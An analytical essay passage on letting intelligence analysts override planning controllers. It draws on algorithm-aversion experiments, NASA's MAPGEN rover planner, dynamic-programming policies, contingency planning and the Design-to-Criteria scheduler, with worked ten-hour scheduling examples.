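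The meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, report small average effects. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 effects from 76,142 participants in consumer research, and finds an average aversion of about 0.2 standard deviations that varies strongly with the context. Only 67 of the 440 effects come from measures of behaviour, so this literature is mostly about what people say they think or would do. *Interaction Context is Key* pools 32 experiments on remedies for aversion and finds an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations, rising to 0.55 for remedies that change the setting in which people meet the algorithm. The paper picks out two remedies as most promising: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither gives anyone control, so 0.55 should not be read as the effect of letting people override.

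### MAPGEN and the Mars rovers

MAPGEN's users were professionals doing real work under time pressure, so they are better stand-ins for analysts than students guessing test scores. Its developers, John Bresina, Ari Jónsson, Paul Morris and Kanna Rajan, described it in *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan, 2005). Every Martian day, ground staff had 19.5 hours to study what a rover had sent back, decide what it should do next and prepare its commands. The scientists deliberately asked for more than the rover could do. A staff member called the Tactical Activity Planner used MAPGEN to fit their requests and engineering work into a plan that obeyed the safety rules, and then had to defend the plan at a meeting of scientists and mission specialists.

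The operator could change activities and the constraints between them, or move an activity out of the plan and into a "hopper" of waiting requests. The operator could also choose among three levels of automation, telling MAPGEN to plan everything, to plan a selected group of requests, or to put one request as near as possible to a chosen time.

MAPGEN repaired the plan whenever the operator moved something. The screen showed a fixed time for each activity, but the software also kept a network of limits on when activities could start, and used them to calculate the earliest and latest permissible start for each one. In an invented example, one measurement starts at 10:00 and another at 10:40, and the second must start at least 30 minutes after the first and no later than 12:00. The software lets the operator drag the first measurement no later than 11:30. If the operator drops it at 11:00,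 the second moves to 11:30, the permissible time closest to its old one. MAPGEN was designed to change the existing plan as little as possible, so that operators would not lose their earlier choices.

Some of the limits came from MAPGEN's own decisions. When two activities could not overlap, the software had to put one of them first. An ordinary move kept that order and pushed the other activity along, while a "super-move" suspended the order so that the operator could reverse it. Operators sometimes wanted to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule, but MAPGEN did not allow this. The developers designed a way to switch rules off but never had the chance to build it. Like the forecasters, operators could change the software's output only within limits.

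MAPGEN worked out a new consistent set of times after each edit instead of relying on contingency plans. Its history is therefore relevant to whether people accept software they can override, but not to whether a stored policy can handle overrides.

The developers had ruled out a planner that would turn goals into a finished plan at the push of a button, because the mission needed its staff's expertise. In early tests, operators also found a complete automatic plan too hard to analyse in the time they had. The program kept a command to plan everything, which produced plans with close to the maximum number of observations. Operators rarely used it, preferring to add a few requests at a time, even though doing so repeatedly gave a similar result.

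Operators avoided the "plan everything" command even though they could edit its plans like any other, which suggests that the power to override is not enough for acceptance. Bresina and colleagues give two reasons: the plans had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting, and they did not account for preferences that nobody had managed to encode. The developers' clearest lesson was that the software needed to give better explanations, above all when it could not do what the operator asked. During planning, its explanation was a set of conflicting constraints that could run to hundreds of items, and only the developers used it.

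This evidence consists of the developers' observations of a single mission, with no other version of the program to compare. The mission had adopted MAPGEN, so operators' use of it is weak evidence that they were willing to use it. Their choice among its commands is more informative because they made it freely.

### The evidence from intelligence analysts

There is little direct evidence about intelligence analysts. In *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999) observed ten professional analysts explaining the failure of the Ariane 501 rocket, a subject outside their expertise. They had about 2,000 reports to draw on and a tight deadline. All ten narrowed their searches quickly by adding keywords, and all missed some of the nine best documents. Four who found and relied on some of those documents took longer, read more and made fewer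 inaccurate statements than four who did not. An agent that chose sources well could clearly have helped, but these analysts had only basic search and browsing tools and no controller to accept or refuse.

Surveys of other professions also suggest that the power to overrule an algorithm is not enough to make people accept it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite one survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31 per cent of whom used algorithms when making clinical predictions, and another of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom either did without algorithms or gave them too little weight. These people could presumably have overruled a formula whenever they liked. Experts may also be less willing to accept algorithms than the lay people in most experiments. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that in the experiments of Logg and colleagues, experts were especially inclined to follow their own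 judgement over an algorithm's advice.

### Why people want to override

Whether the laboratory results apply to analysts depends on why people want to overrule a machine. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) attributes the aversion to several mechanisms, including a desire for agency. Different mechanisms suggest different effects of allowing an override.

If people simply want some say in the outcome, a small power to change it should please them nearly as much as a large one, whether or not that power is useful. The experiments with adjustable forecasts fit this prediction closely. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found the same preference when the forecasts came from another participant with no expertise, so the wish for some say is not limited to machines. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites evidence that forecasters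 who choose the statistical model and its settings are more satisfied and change its output less afterwards. A designer who accepted this explanation might let analysts pick the sources at the start and expect fewer overrides during the search.

People may instead want to override because they have information the machine lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe Alibaba warehouse workers who packed some orders into smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended, because the algorithm did not account for goods that fold or compress. If this is why people override, they should care a lot about how far they can depart from the machine's choice, and should lose interest in overriding once the model includes the missing information. This does not explain the laboratory results, because participants had the same information as the model, and an adjustment of two percentiles would have been too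 small to make use of any more. Analysts often have private knowledge, for instance about which sources are reliable, so they may want much more freedom than the forecasters did.

Accountability could also matter. In the same workshop volume as the MAPGEN paper, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens argue that operators who must answer to others for a plan need software that helps them explain it, and that when the stakes are high, a human should approve the plan before anyone carries it out. If accountability is the main reason for acceptance, acceptance should depend on who will question the analyst afterwards, and an override without an explanation should do little to increase it. The forecasters answered to nobody, so their behaviour doesn't test this hypothesis. The MAPGEN operators did have to answer to others, and they behaved much as it predicts.

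If people need to understand the machine, regardless of any audience, explanations should raise acceptance even when people cannot change anything. Bohlen and colleagues found little support for this, while the MAPGEN team found explanations badly lacking. The two findings are compatible because Bohlen's participants, who were guessing bicycle rentals, already understood the subject and only had to decide whether to rely on a number, whereas MAPGEN's rover planners had to know why an activity would not fit to do something about it.

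Two further explanations imply that the power to override does not address people's reasons for rejecting algorithms. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. If so, the remedy is to tell people that the algorithm learns. *Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should* argues that people may refuse an algorithm because of their values rather than a bias. An analyst who believes that no machine should decide whom to investigate will not accept one just because they can override it.

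An analyst is more like the rover planner than the forecaster, since analysts have both private knowledge and readers who will question them. If so, the two-percentile result is a poor guide to how much freedom analysts would want, and they would probably need a good explanation of what the controller is doing as well as the power to override it. The shift in the RESIN team's account from overriding in 2007 to explanation in 2009 therefore seems sensible.

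### Acceptance and misplaced trust

One might object that the power to override wins people over for a bad reason. Being allowed to adjust a forecast by up to two percentiles can hardly improve it, yet this persuaded many more people to commit to the model. The vendor of a poor controller could presumably get the same benefit by adding an override button that does very little.

The third study by Dietvorst and colleagues gives this objection some support. Everyone used the same model, but after the first round, people who had been able to change its forecasts had more confidence in it, relative to their confidence in themselves, than people who had used it unchanged. For the next round, 30 per cent of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of the other group. Part of the difference may have arisen because people who used the unchanged model made no forecasts of their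 own, and so never learned how large their errors would have been. But to the extent that control itself raised people's opinion of the model, it did so without giving them any information about the model's quality.

In that experiment, the participants' higher opinion was correct because the model outperformed them. They knew its average error and earned more by relying on it. If the model had been worse than their own judgement, the same boost in confidence would have cost them money.

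The power to override a poor controller protects people only if they notice its errors, since only then can they correct them or abandon the controller if there are too many. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023), an article on software that selects reports for intelligence analysts, argues that user controls are a weak safeguard because few people adjust them on real recommendation systems, and analysts whose beliefs the software has already shaped are badly placed to detect its bias. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, would make analysts even less likely to notice errors.

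Overriding can also keep unjustified distrust from being corrected. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision maker sees how good a machine's advice was only after choosing to act. Even a perfectly rational decision maker may never learn how good the machine is, and may overrule it indefinitely. Similarly, an analyst who vetoes every search of the port records never sees what the records would have shown.

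The objection does not affect the first premise, which concerns only what people will accept, but it does undermine any inference from acceptance to quality. A development team could check for the problem by giving some analysts a good controller and others a poor one, with the same power to override, and seeing whether the second group stops using its controllers more often. If both groups kept their controllers equally often, the power to override would be reassuring analysts without helping them tell a good controller from a bad one.

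## How a policy computed in advance continues after an override

In their second claim of 2007, Liu and colleagues predicted that the contingency plans in TIBOR's policy would still work after an analyst overruled the controller. They said no more about it, but the work that introduced their method for computing the policy had already given a good argument for this prediction.

The method is dynamic programming, invented by the mathematician Richard Bellman. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) described the usual way to plan a series of decisions as listing every possible sequence, working out what each would return and picking the best. He objected that this demands far too much information, since someone who always knows what to do in the present state never needs to know the later decisions in advance. An optimal policy can therefore be a rule that gives a decision for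 each state. Bellman's principle of optimality states that, "whatever the initial state and initial decisions are", the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results.

After an override, a controller with a policy only has to observe the state it is in and look up the action, regardless of who made the earlier decisions or whether they were wise. By contrast, an override can make a controller with a fixed schedule lose its place in the list.

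A solver may prepare for overrides even if nobody intended it to. Before it can reject an action, it has to compute the action's value, which requires working out the best way to continue after that action. The controller needs this information if the analyst insists on the rejected action.

### Ten hours left

An invented example can show how far the argument goes. An agent has ten hours until a deadline, and unfinished work earns nothing. It can do one search of an image archive and one transcript task, each in a full or reduced version.

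| Action | Points | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A: full image search | 30 | 6 (probability 0.3) or 8 (probability 0.7) |
| B: quick image search | 12 | 3 |
| C: full reading of the transcripts | 16 | 4 |
| D: reading a sample of the transcripts | 6 | 2 |

The best policy starts with A. If A takes six hours, C fits into the remaining four and the total is 46. If A takes eight, only D fits and the total is 36. The average is $0.3 \times 46 + 0.7 \times 36 = 39$.

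A fixed schedule of A and then C averages 34.8, because C misses the deadline seven times in ten. Comparison with this schedule overstates the policy's advantage, much as the comparison in TIBOR's experiment did. The best fixed schedule is A and then D, which always finishes in time and earns 36. Choosing the transcript task after seeing how long A took therefore adds 3 points.

The controller still has a choice to make in six situations, and a full policy has an entry for each.

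| Situation | Best next action | Expected points still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done, 10 hours left | A | 39 |
| A done, 4 hours left | C | 16 |
| A done, 2 hours left | D | 6 |
| B done, 7 hours left | C | 16 |
| C done, 6 hours left | B | 12 |
| D done, 8 hours left | A | 30 |

Now the analyst insists on C first, perhaps because a colleague is waiting for the transcripts. Four hours later the controller is in the fifth row. A finishes within six hours only three times in ten, so starting it would earn 9 points on average, while B is certain to earn 12. The controller therefore runs B, for a total of 28. A controller with a fixed schedule would resume with A, for an average total of 25. The analyst's order didn't concern images, but it changed which image search was best, and the policy already included the best choice for that situation.

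### What the override costs

The price of an override, according to the model, is the difference between the best action value in the current state and the action value of what the analyst chose:

$$\text{cost}(s,a) = \max_{b} Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)$$

At the start of the example, $Q$ is 39 for A, 36 for D, and 28 for both B and C. Insisting on C loses 11 points. Insisting on D loses only 3, because it leaves eight hours, in which A is sure to finish. An analyst would probably not guess from the list of actions that reading a sample of the transcripts first loses very little, while reading them in full first loses much more. A control panel could show these differences before the analyst decides, since the solver has already computed them.

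The loss of 11 points is an average. Doing C first leads to exactly 28 points, whereas starting with A would have led to 36 points seven times in ten and 46 otherwise, so the analyst loses either 8 or 18 points. The formula assumes that the analyst does not override the controller again. If more overrides are likely, the value of continuing optimally overestimates what will follow.

The override reduces the policy's value from 39 to 28, a loss of 11 points, and the value of the schedule of A and then C from 34.8 to 25, a loss of 9.8. The policy loses slightly more because it started higher, but it still finishes 3 points ahead. Its contingency plans absorb the override in the sense that the controller makes the best of the new situation, though they don't recover the 11 points.

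The loss from an override also depends on its timing. Suppose the half-finished search is worth nothing. If the analyst stops A after three hours, the remaining seven are just enough for B and C, so the loss is again 11. If the analyst stops A after five hours, the best remaining option is B and D, which together are worth 18, so the loss is 21. Raja, Lesser and Wagner (1998), in *A more complex view of schedule uncertainty based on contingency analysis*, found something similar for failures, where running a risky step earlier could leave enough time for an alternative.

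### Coverage and the size of a full policy

The controller could turn to B only because its policy had an entry for "C done, 6 hours left", a state its own choices never lead to. Without an override, it starts with A and then uses the second or third row of the table, so a plan with just the first three rows would also earn 39. But that plan would have no entry to follow after an order to do C first.

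Storing six rows instead of three is easy, but the number of states grows very quickly with the size of the task. Alexander, Raja and Musliner (2008) calculate this growth in *Controlling Deliberation in a Markov Decision Process-Based Agent* for Taems task structures, the kind TIBOR used. If $n$ actions are available in a state, each with $q$ possible qualities, $c$ possible costs and $d$ possible durations, the state has $n \cdot q \cdot c \cdot d$ immediate successors. Four actions, each with two possible qualities, one cost and two durations, give 16 successors. Four such steps give 65,536 possible histories, although some end in the same state.

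TIBOR's translation from task structure to MDP expanded every possible outcome of each action. For a task as small as Rob_A_Store, its policy therefore probably covered substitutions among the listed methods, provided the rules for combining methods allowed them. Liu and colleagues hoped to move on to questions like whether a pandemic would strike a region within two months, for which a complete policy table is much less likely to be practical.

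Researchers in planning had argued about complete tables in the 1980s. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Schoppers proposed giving a robot a "universal plan", which specifies a reaction for every situation the planner anticipates without committing the robot to one course of events. He meant such plans to handle even sabotage, such as a baby knocking over the blocks the robot is trying to stack. A planner can treat an analyst's override much as it treats the baby's interference.

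Two years later Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, replied that the table would be too big. With $n$ independent yes-or-no sensors there are $2^n$ situations, so 30 sensors already give more than a billion. Ginsberg also showed, by counting, that most tables can't be compressed into a small electronic circuit that computes the right action from the sensors. If there are $a$ basic actions, which the robot may combine, there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ different tables, but at most $16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$ different circuits with $g$ gates. A typical table therefore needs a circuit with a number of gates of the order of $2^n$.

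The weak point of this argument is the word "typical", because the plans people want are not tables filled in at random. Many have an obvious pattern. The ten-hour policy, for instance, nearly reduces to "pick the most valuable pair of tasks that can still finish". Ginsberg accepted that particular plans might compress well but thought it was up to Schoppers to show that useful ones do. Schoppers defended the approach in what *On the Size of Reactive Plans* calls a famous debate.

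Ginsberg did not object to planning in advance for every reasonably likely contingency, or even for the "vaguely likely" ones. The 2007 argument requires only this kind of planning, as long as the designer counts overrides among the likely contingencies. Most methods for keeping a plan small leave overrides out.

### Partial policies

Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues describe one such method in *Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains*. Their solver improves a policy in rounds, and the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states. It therefore plans only for a limited set of states, called the envelope, which starts small and grows while time allows. A single extra state, called OUT, represents everything outside the envelope. If the agent leaves the envelope, it uses simple default reactions or computes a new plan.

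To decide how to extend the envelope, the planner can look at its fringe, the states outside the envelope that the agent could reach in one step by following the current policy. This works well for unlucky outcomes of the policy's own actions, but it misses states that the agent can reach only through an override, because the fringe excludes them. Suppose the envelope in the ten-hour example consists of the first three rows of the table. The probability of leaving it before the work is over is zero as long as the controller makes the choices, but one if the analyst chooses C. A planner checking its envelope would not detect this problem, because it considers only the choices in its own policy.

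A partial policy also makes the cost formula less reliable. The value of C first is now 16 plus the designer's estimate of the value of OUT. If that estimate were zero, the panel would show the analyst a loss of 23 points for C first, when the true loss is 11.

Raja's later work with Alexander and Musliner describes an agent related to TIBOR that uses a partial policy. This IU-agent (for "informed unrolling") carries out a Taems task while expanding its MDP. It gives priority to the states it is most likely to reach under an optimal policy, and pauses now and then to compute a partial policy from what it has expanded so far. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two ways the agent can reach a state its policy doesn't cover. It falls "off the end" when it reaches a state it has not yet expanded, and "off the side" when it reaches one it has expanded but has not yet computed an action for.

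States that follow an action the controller would not choose have low priority. After an override, the IU-agent may therefore reach a state that it has not expanded, or one for which it does not yet have an action. In either case, it stops using its MDP and picks actions greedily for the rest of the task, so a single override might stop the controller from planning ahead.

The harm this does depends on how many linked decisions are left. Only one is left after C in the ten-hour example, and a greedy controller would correctly prefer 12 certain points to an average of 9. Alexander and colleagues included a group of test problems built from long chains in which each task enables the next. The agent earned nothing on these unless it expanded the complete problem in time. A better method for deciding when to expand and when to recompute the policy raised its average quality from 0 to 2.33 in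 that group and by 12.6 per cent across all 169 test problems. They found that a greedy approach may do well when the constraints are loose. TIBOR's tasks contain enabling links too, but the chains are short.

None of these tests involved a person. The IU-agent fell off its policy because of chance events and a lack of computing time, and human intervention would have been another cause.

### Plans with a limited number of branches

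Plans for a Mars rover have to be small for different reasons. Meuleau and Smith (2003), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, explain that scientists and operators must be able to display, understand and modify a plan, that engineers have little time to simulate it in detail, and that the rover's storage and radio link are limited. They therefore look for the best plan with at most $k$ branch points, which is the best fixed sequence of actions when $k=0$ and the optimal policy when $k$ is unlimited.

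A solver cannot apply Bellman's shortcut directly to a limited plan. The shortcut works backwards, finding the best continuation for each state and then the best action leading to those states, but a limited plan's actions between branches cannot depend on the state. The solver therefore has to find the one continuation that is best across all the states the agent might be in. After A in the ten-hour example, a plan with no branches must use the same transcript task whether four hours remain or two. C would earn 16 points with probability 0.3, an average of 4.8, so D is the better choice because it earns a certain 6.

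Meuleau and Smith solve the problem by planning over the probabilities of being in each state and adding a special action, "observe and branch", which the planner can use up to $k$ times. Each use reveals the state and lets the plan continue differently for each possible state. Once all $k$ are used, the rest of every branch is a fixed sequence of actions.

The hard part is deciding where to place the branch points. With 10 possible observations and 3 branch points in the plan, there are 55 versions of the first "observe and branch" action, one for each way of distributing the other two branch points. If each branch point has only two exits, and the planner can divide the 10 observations between them in any way, there are 3,066 versions. Restricting branches to thresholds, such as "more than three hours left", reduces this to 27. Thresholds would suit an analysis agent well, because the time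 remaining is what matters most often.

In tests on two small problems, a maze and a choice between two doors with a tiger behind one, the method was much faster than checking every possible plan. It was slower on a large empty grid because it works backwards, computing a value for every state at every time, and the agent could reach only a small fraction of the grid's states before the deadline.

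In the ten-hour problem, the best plan with no branches earns 36. Adding one branch, after A, raises this to 39, which is as good as the full policy. Allowing a hundred branches would change nothing, because the algorithm uses a branch only if it increases the expected reward. A branch for an override never increases the expected reward in a model where nobody overrides the controller. The contingency plans that make a policy better than a schedule may therefore be quite different from the ones needed after an override, and TIBOR's good results against fixed schedules are no evidence that its policy included plans for overrides.

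Meuleau and Smith first compute a table of values for every starting point and then extract a compact plan from it, so the missing information may still be in the table. If the system keeps the table as well as the plan, the controller can consult it after an override. A rover may not have enough storage for both, but an analysis agent running in a data centre does.

The same table helps when the analyst brings the deadline forward. A backward calculation builds the solution for a long period from solutions for shorter ones, so a table computed for ten hours already includes the solution for seven. A solver that works forwards from the start and lets each action run to its end has no entry for "nothing done, 7 hours left", because no sequence of completed actions leads there. The analyst who stopped A after three hours would be in that state. Even a policy that covers every outcome of every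 listed action can therefore lack an entry for an interruption.

### Orders that outlast the moment

In another reply to the example of the baby, Ginsberg argued that a person whose block the baby kept moving would eventually try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom. The right reaction depends on whether the baby is likely to keep interfering, which the positions of the blocks do not show.

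Vetoes raise the same problem. If the analyst vetoes A at the start, the controller's state is unchanged, with ten hours left and nothing done. The controller needs a record of whether the analyst meant "not now" or "never".

When an override means "not now", the controller can follow a ranked list of actions for each state, taking the first one available. In *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) proved that such a list is the best policy when some actions are unavailable at random, as when an advertiser's budget has run out and a website cannot show that advertisement. A list is enough because an action's value does not depend on which other actions are available at that moment. In the ten-hour example, the list for the initial state is A, D, and then B and C in either order. If the analyst refuses A for now, the controller does D, returns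 to A with eight hours left, and earns 36.

If the analyst meant "never", continuing with the policy yields a total of only 18. The controller does D because D leaves enough time for A, then proposes A. The analyst refuses again, and only B remains. A controller that treated the first refusal as permanent would have done B and C for 28. Without A, starting with B or C yields 28 and starting with D yields 18, so D should move from second on the list to last.

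Boutilier and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. They assume that the chance of an action being available depends only on the current state, but a standing veto makes it depend on an earlier decision too. One remedy is to record in the state whether each action is permitted or forbidden, which can multiply the number of states by as much as $2^m$ for $m$ actions. The factor is 16 for the four actions in the example and 256 for the eight methods of Rob_A_Store. Only vetoes that an analyst might plausibly make permanent need to be recorded, so the real increase could be far smaller. The other remedy is to delete the vetoed action and compute a new plan during the search.

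Both remedies require the analyst to tell the controller which kind of veto it is. The analyst can't do this with a single button marked "refuse", but could with two buttons, though choosing between them adds a decision. In the example, the difference between the two kinds of veto is worth 10 points.

A standing order can also be a rule, such as "use nothing from that source", or a preference for one kind of evidence. If any standing order affects what the controller may do later and the state does not record it, two situations that call for different actions look identical in the table.

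### When the model is wrong

The formula for the loss from an override never gives a negative number because it compares the analyst's choice with the best action in the controller's own model. Under that model, no override helps. Analysts who override because they know something the model lacks expect the override to help, and they may be right.

Suppose the analyst knows that the transcripts are more valuable than the model assumes, and let their true worth be $x$ instead of 16. Doing C first and then B earns $x + 12$. Starting with A leads to C three times in ten and to D otherwise, so it earns $0.3(30 + x) + 0.7 \times 36 = 34.2 + 0.3x$. C first is the better choice when

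$$x + 12 > 34.2 + 0.3x, \quad \text{that is, when } x > 31.7 \text{ (approximately)}.$$

For this override to improve the result, the model would have to undervalue the transcripts by about half. If their true value is 40, starting with C yields 52 points and starting with A yields 46.2, so the override gains 5.8 points, even though the controller's log records a loss of 11.

This error does no damage after the override, because once C is complete, its worth no longer affects what to do next, and B is still the right choice. An error about A is more serious. Suppose the analyst knows that the image archive is running fast today and that A will certainly take six hours. Then A and C fit into the ten hours in either order, for a total of 46, and asking for C first should not lower that total. But the controller's estimate is still that A will probably take eight hours, so after C it switches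 to B and the total is 28. The crude controller, which crosses C off its list and resumes with A, would get all 46. The contingency plan does worse than the fixed schedule here because it responds correctly to a wrong estimate. Switching to B is a mistake whenever the true probability of a six-hour search is above 0.4.

An override by itself changes one action and does not update the agent's model. An analyst who overrides the agent because of private information should therefore give it that information along with the order.

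The model can also be wrong about the person. Burks, Loefgren and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search*, built a robot that searches several rooms for a moving target while a person watches the security cameras. At each step, a policy computed in advance selects a movement and a question for the person, such as whether the target is in the kitchen. The robot can keep searching without answers because the policy gives an action for any estimate of where the target is. However, Burks and colleagues acknowledge that they did not allow for unanswered questions when they solved for the policy. They suggest adding "no answer" as a possible observation and perhaps a model of the person's attention. Without such changes, the robot presumably overestimates the value of its questions when the person is busy.

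Redirection causes a more severe form of the same fault. If the analyst says that only the transcripts matter now, the controller is still in the state "nothing done, 10 hours left", and the table still gives A. Under the new goal, starting with A yields 9 points on average, because C fits afterwards only three times in ten, while starting with C yields 16. The lookup therefore succeeds but returns the wrong action. An agent that has left its envelope detects that it has no plan, but this one gets no signal that every number in its table was computed for a goal the analyst has dropped.

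### Guarantees under any human input

So far, there has been no limit on how many points an override could lose. Some requirements are too important for an override to break, such as never querying a source that the law puts off limits. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks* (Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas, 2018) describes a controller for mobile robots that satisfies such requirements whatever the human operator does.

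They divide the robot's instructions into hard constraints, which it must always obey, and soft ones, which may give way. The operator can push the robot off course with a joystick at any time. The command that reaches the motors is

$$u = u_r + \kappa\, u_h$$

where $u_r$ is the robot's own steering, $u_h$ is the operator's input and $\kappa$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The program first works out which states are traps, meaning that from them the robot could no longer satisfy the hard constraints. Far from any trap, $\kappa$ is 1 and the operator's input has its full effect. As the robot approaches a trap, $\kappa$ falls smoothly, and it reaches 0 at a set safety distance. From there on the robot's own steering, which points away from the trap, is the only influence left.

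Guo and colleagues prove that the hard constraints then hold for every possible human input, even if the operator is incompetent or malicious. The proof assumes that the robot's own steering is sound and its map of the traps is correct, so the guarantee does not cover modelling errors.

A simulation tested the design in an office measuring 100 metres by 45. The hard constraints were to keep making certain deliveries indefinitely and never to enter one particular room, and the soft constraint was to avoid one of the corridors. The robot let the operator drive it through that corridor. When the operator later tried for 100 seconds to drive it into the forbidden room, the weight on the operator's input dropped towards zero and the robot carried on with its deliveries.

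The same idea would work for an analysis agent, with a yes-or-no decision in place of a sliding weight. Suppose a supervisor requires the full image search, A, to finish by the deadline in the ten-hour example. Any state with fewer than eight hours left and A not yet started is then a trap, because A might not finish in time. The controller could let the analyst begin with D, which leaves exactly eight hours. It would have to refuse C, which leaves six, and B, which uses up the one permitted image search. The policy still supplies the best continuation after any override the controller accepts.

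This kind of guarantee prevents the analyst from overriding the controller wherever an override could break a hard constraint. That may be acceptable when the constraint is a legal prohibition. But as designers turn more of their preferences into hard constraints, the analyst's options narrow toward only those the controller would choose itself.

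## Replanning when the stored plan has no branch

After an override, the controller may reach a state the stored policy doesn't cover, as when the analyst interrupts a search halfway. Or the policy may have an entry for the state, but one that the solver computed for a goal the analyst has since dropped. In either case the controller has to replan from its current state. Contingency planning makes the same kind of calculation before execution, for states that may never arise.

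### Planning before or during the work

Planning for contingencies takes more computing in total, because most of the branches go unused. It can still be the better choice if computing time is plentiful beforehand and scarce later. *Modeling Uncertainty and its Implications to Design-to-Criteria Scheduling* (Wagner, Raja and Lesser, 1999) gives the example of a large telescope. Its scheduler can spend hours on a plan while the telescope is idle during the day, but observing time at night is too valuable to waste.

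The number of points lost by pausing to replan depends on how much slack is left. In the ten-hour example, suppose the analyst insists on doing D, the sample of the transcripts, first. Exactly eight hours then remain, and A, the full image search, may need all of them. A controller with a stored policy starts A at once and earns 30 more points. If the controller needs ten minutes to work out a new plan, A will miss the deadline seven times in ten. The best remaining choice is then the quick image search, worth 12 points, so the delay loses 18 points. If the analyst had insisted on C, the full reading, six hours would remain and the best next step would take three, so the controller could spend almost three hours replanning without losing any points.

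Replanning covers more situations than a stored plan because it works from any state the model can describe, including states nobody anticipated. However, it can't recover the hours already spent.

For the user, a contingency plan is more predictable than replanning, at least if the plan is small. An analyst can read beforehand that the agent will try satellite images if the port records are blank. When the controller replans, the analyst learns of the new plan only after something has gone wrong, and it may differ from the old one in places unrelated to the problem. MAPGEN's developers dealt with this by making the program change the plan as little as possible after each edit.

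### The Design-to-Criteria scheduler

Design-to-Criteria, the University of Massachusetts scheduler that Raja worked on before TIBOR, replans by default. It takes a Taems task structure and a client's criteria, such as how much quality matters compared with speed, cost or certainty, and returns a fixed list of steps. If a step fails, the agent runs the scheduler again with the results so far and the remaining time. Wagner and Lesser (1999), in *Design-to-Criteria Scheduling*, argue that agents in a changing environment must reschedule anyway, because new requests arrive and assumptions turn out to be wrong. Since they expected to reschedule, they accepted plans with a known chance of failure if the average return was high enough.

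One example is an agent called BIG, which gathers information about personal computers for a client who wants an answer within seven minutes and is willing to pay for it. BIG gets product details from a shop's website and then uses the product names to search for reviews, so the review search is useless if the shop search fails.

| Step | Quality if it succeeds | Chance of failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
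| PC-Connection (shop) | 10 | 20% | 1 or 2, equally likely |
| PC-Mall (shop) | 8.5 | 10% | 2 (10%), 2.5 (10%) or 3 (80%) |
| Consumers Reports (reviews) | 30 | 25% | 3 (90%) or 5 (10%) |

Early versions of Taems recorded only averages, which are 8 for PC-Connection, 7.65 for PC-Mall and 22.5 for the reviews. Adding them up gives 30.5 for starting with PC-Connection and 30.15 for starting with PC-Mall. But the reviews count only if the shop search succeeds, so the correct figures are

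$$\text{PC-Connection first: } 0.8 \times (10 + 22.5) = 26.0$$

$$\text{PC-Mall first: } 0.9 \times (8.5 + 22.5) = 27.9$$

The best schedule has changed, even though every step has the same average as before. The calculation includes no contingency plan, so the gain comes entirely from accounting for possible failure in the model.

The deadline makes the comparison closer than Wagner and colleagues suggest. They say that the PC-Mall schedule meets the client's seven-minute limit, but by their own figures it exceeds that limit 9 per cent of the time. Under their rule for hard deadlines, a late result has zero quality. Applying that rule to the reviews lowers the PC-Mall schedule's quality from 27.9 to 26.1. The other schedule, which uses PC-Connection and the reviews, never takes more than seven minutes, so it loses no quality and the two are practically level.

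Neither figure accounts for replanning, which reverses the order again when it is included. If the agent tries the other shop whenever the first one fails, a PC-Connection failure after one minute usually leaves time for PC-Mall and the reviews, and the rest of the run is worth 25.9 points on average. After a two-minute failure, the reviews will rarely fit, and the rest is worth about 9.5. The average of these two values, multiplied by the 20 per cent chance of failure, adds 3.5 points to the PC-Connection schedule, for a total of 29.5. Replanning adds only 1.7 points to the PC-Mall schedule, for a total of 27.8, because PC-Mall fails less often and takes longer to do so. PC-Connection is therefore the better shop to try first, because its failures come early enough for the agent to recover.

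A scheduler that rates each list of steps separately can't account for this. Wagner and colleagues therefore added an optional second stage, contingency analysis, for cases where a hard deadline might leave no time to recover. It takes the best schedules, finds the steps whose failure would do the most damage, and works out what the agent could still do after each failure.

Their example is a search for reviews of Adobe Photoshop with a deadline of 18 minutes. The best schedule collects benchmarks (6 minutes), finds user reviews (9 minutes) and processes them (3 minutes). Finding the reviews fails a quarter of the time, which makes the whole schedule worthless. The alternative is to search Adobe's own site, which takes 6 or 8 minutes and yields 0.6 on average. If the agent starts with the benchmarks, a failure comes to light after 15 minutes, too late for the alternative. If it looks for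 the user reviews first, it still has nine minutes left. The standard scheduler gives both orders the same rating, 0.97, but the second is really worth $0.97 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 1.12$. (Wagner and colleagues report an average of 1.96 from simulated runs of the second order. This can't be right, because they also calculate that the schedule would average 1.29 if the search never failed.)

A veto in the fifteenth minute would do as much damage as a failure, because the scheduler could replan after either but would have nothing useful left to schedule.

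Contingency analysis helped only in some cases. Wagner and colleagues generated ten task structures at random, then varied how likely the steps were to fail and whether the failures came early or late. When the chance of failure was moderate (11 to 40 per cent), the analysis made a significant difference to two of the ten structures. It made no significant difference to any of them when failures were rare or very common. The largest gain came with late failures, where average quality on the two structures rose from 66 to 80 per cent of the best that any run achieved, and the number of runs without any result fell from 38 to 21 out of 200.

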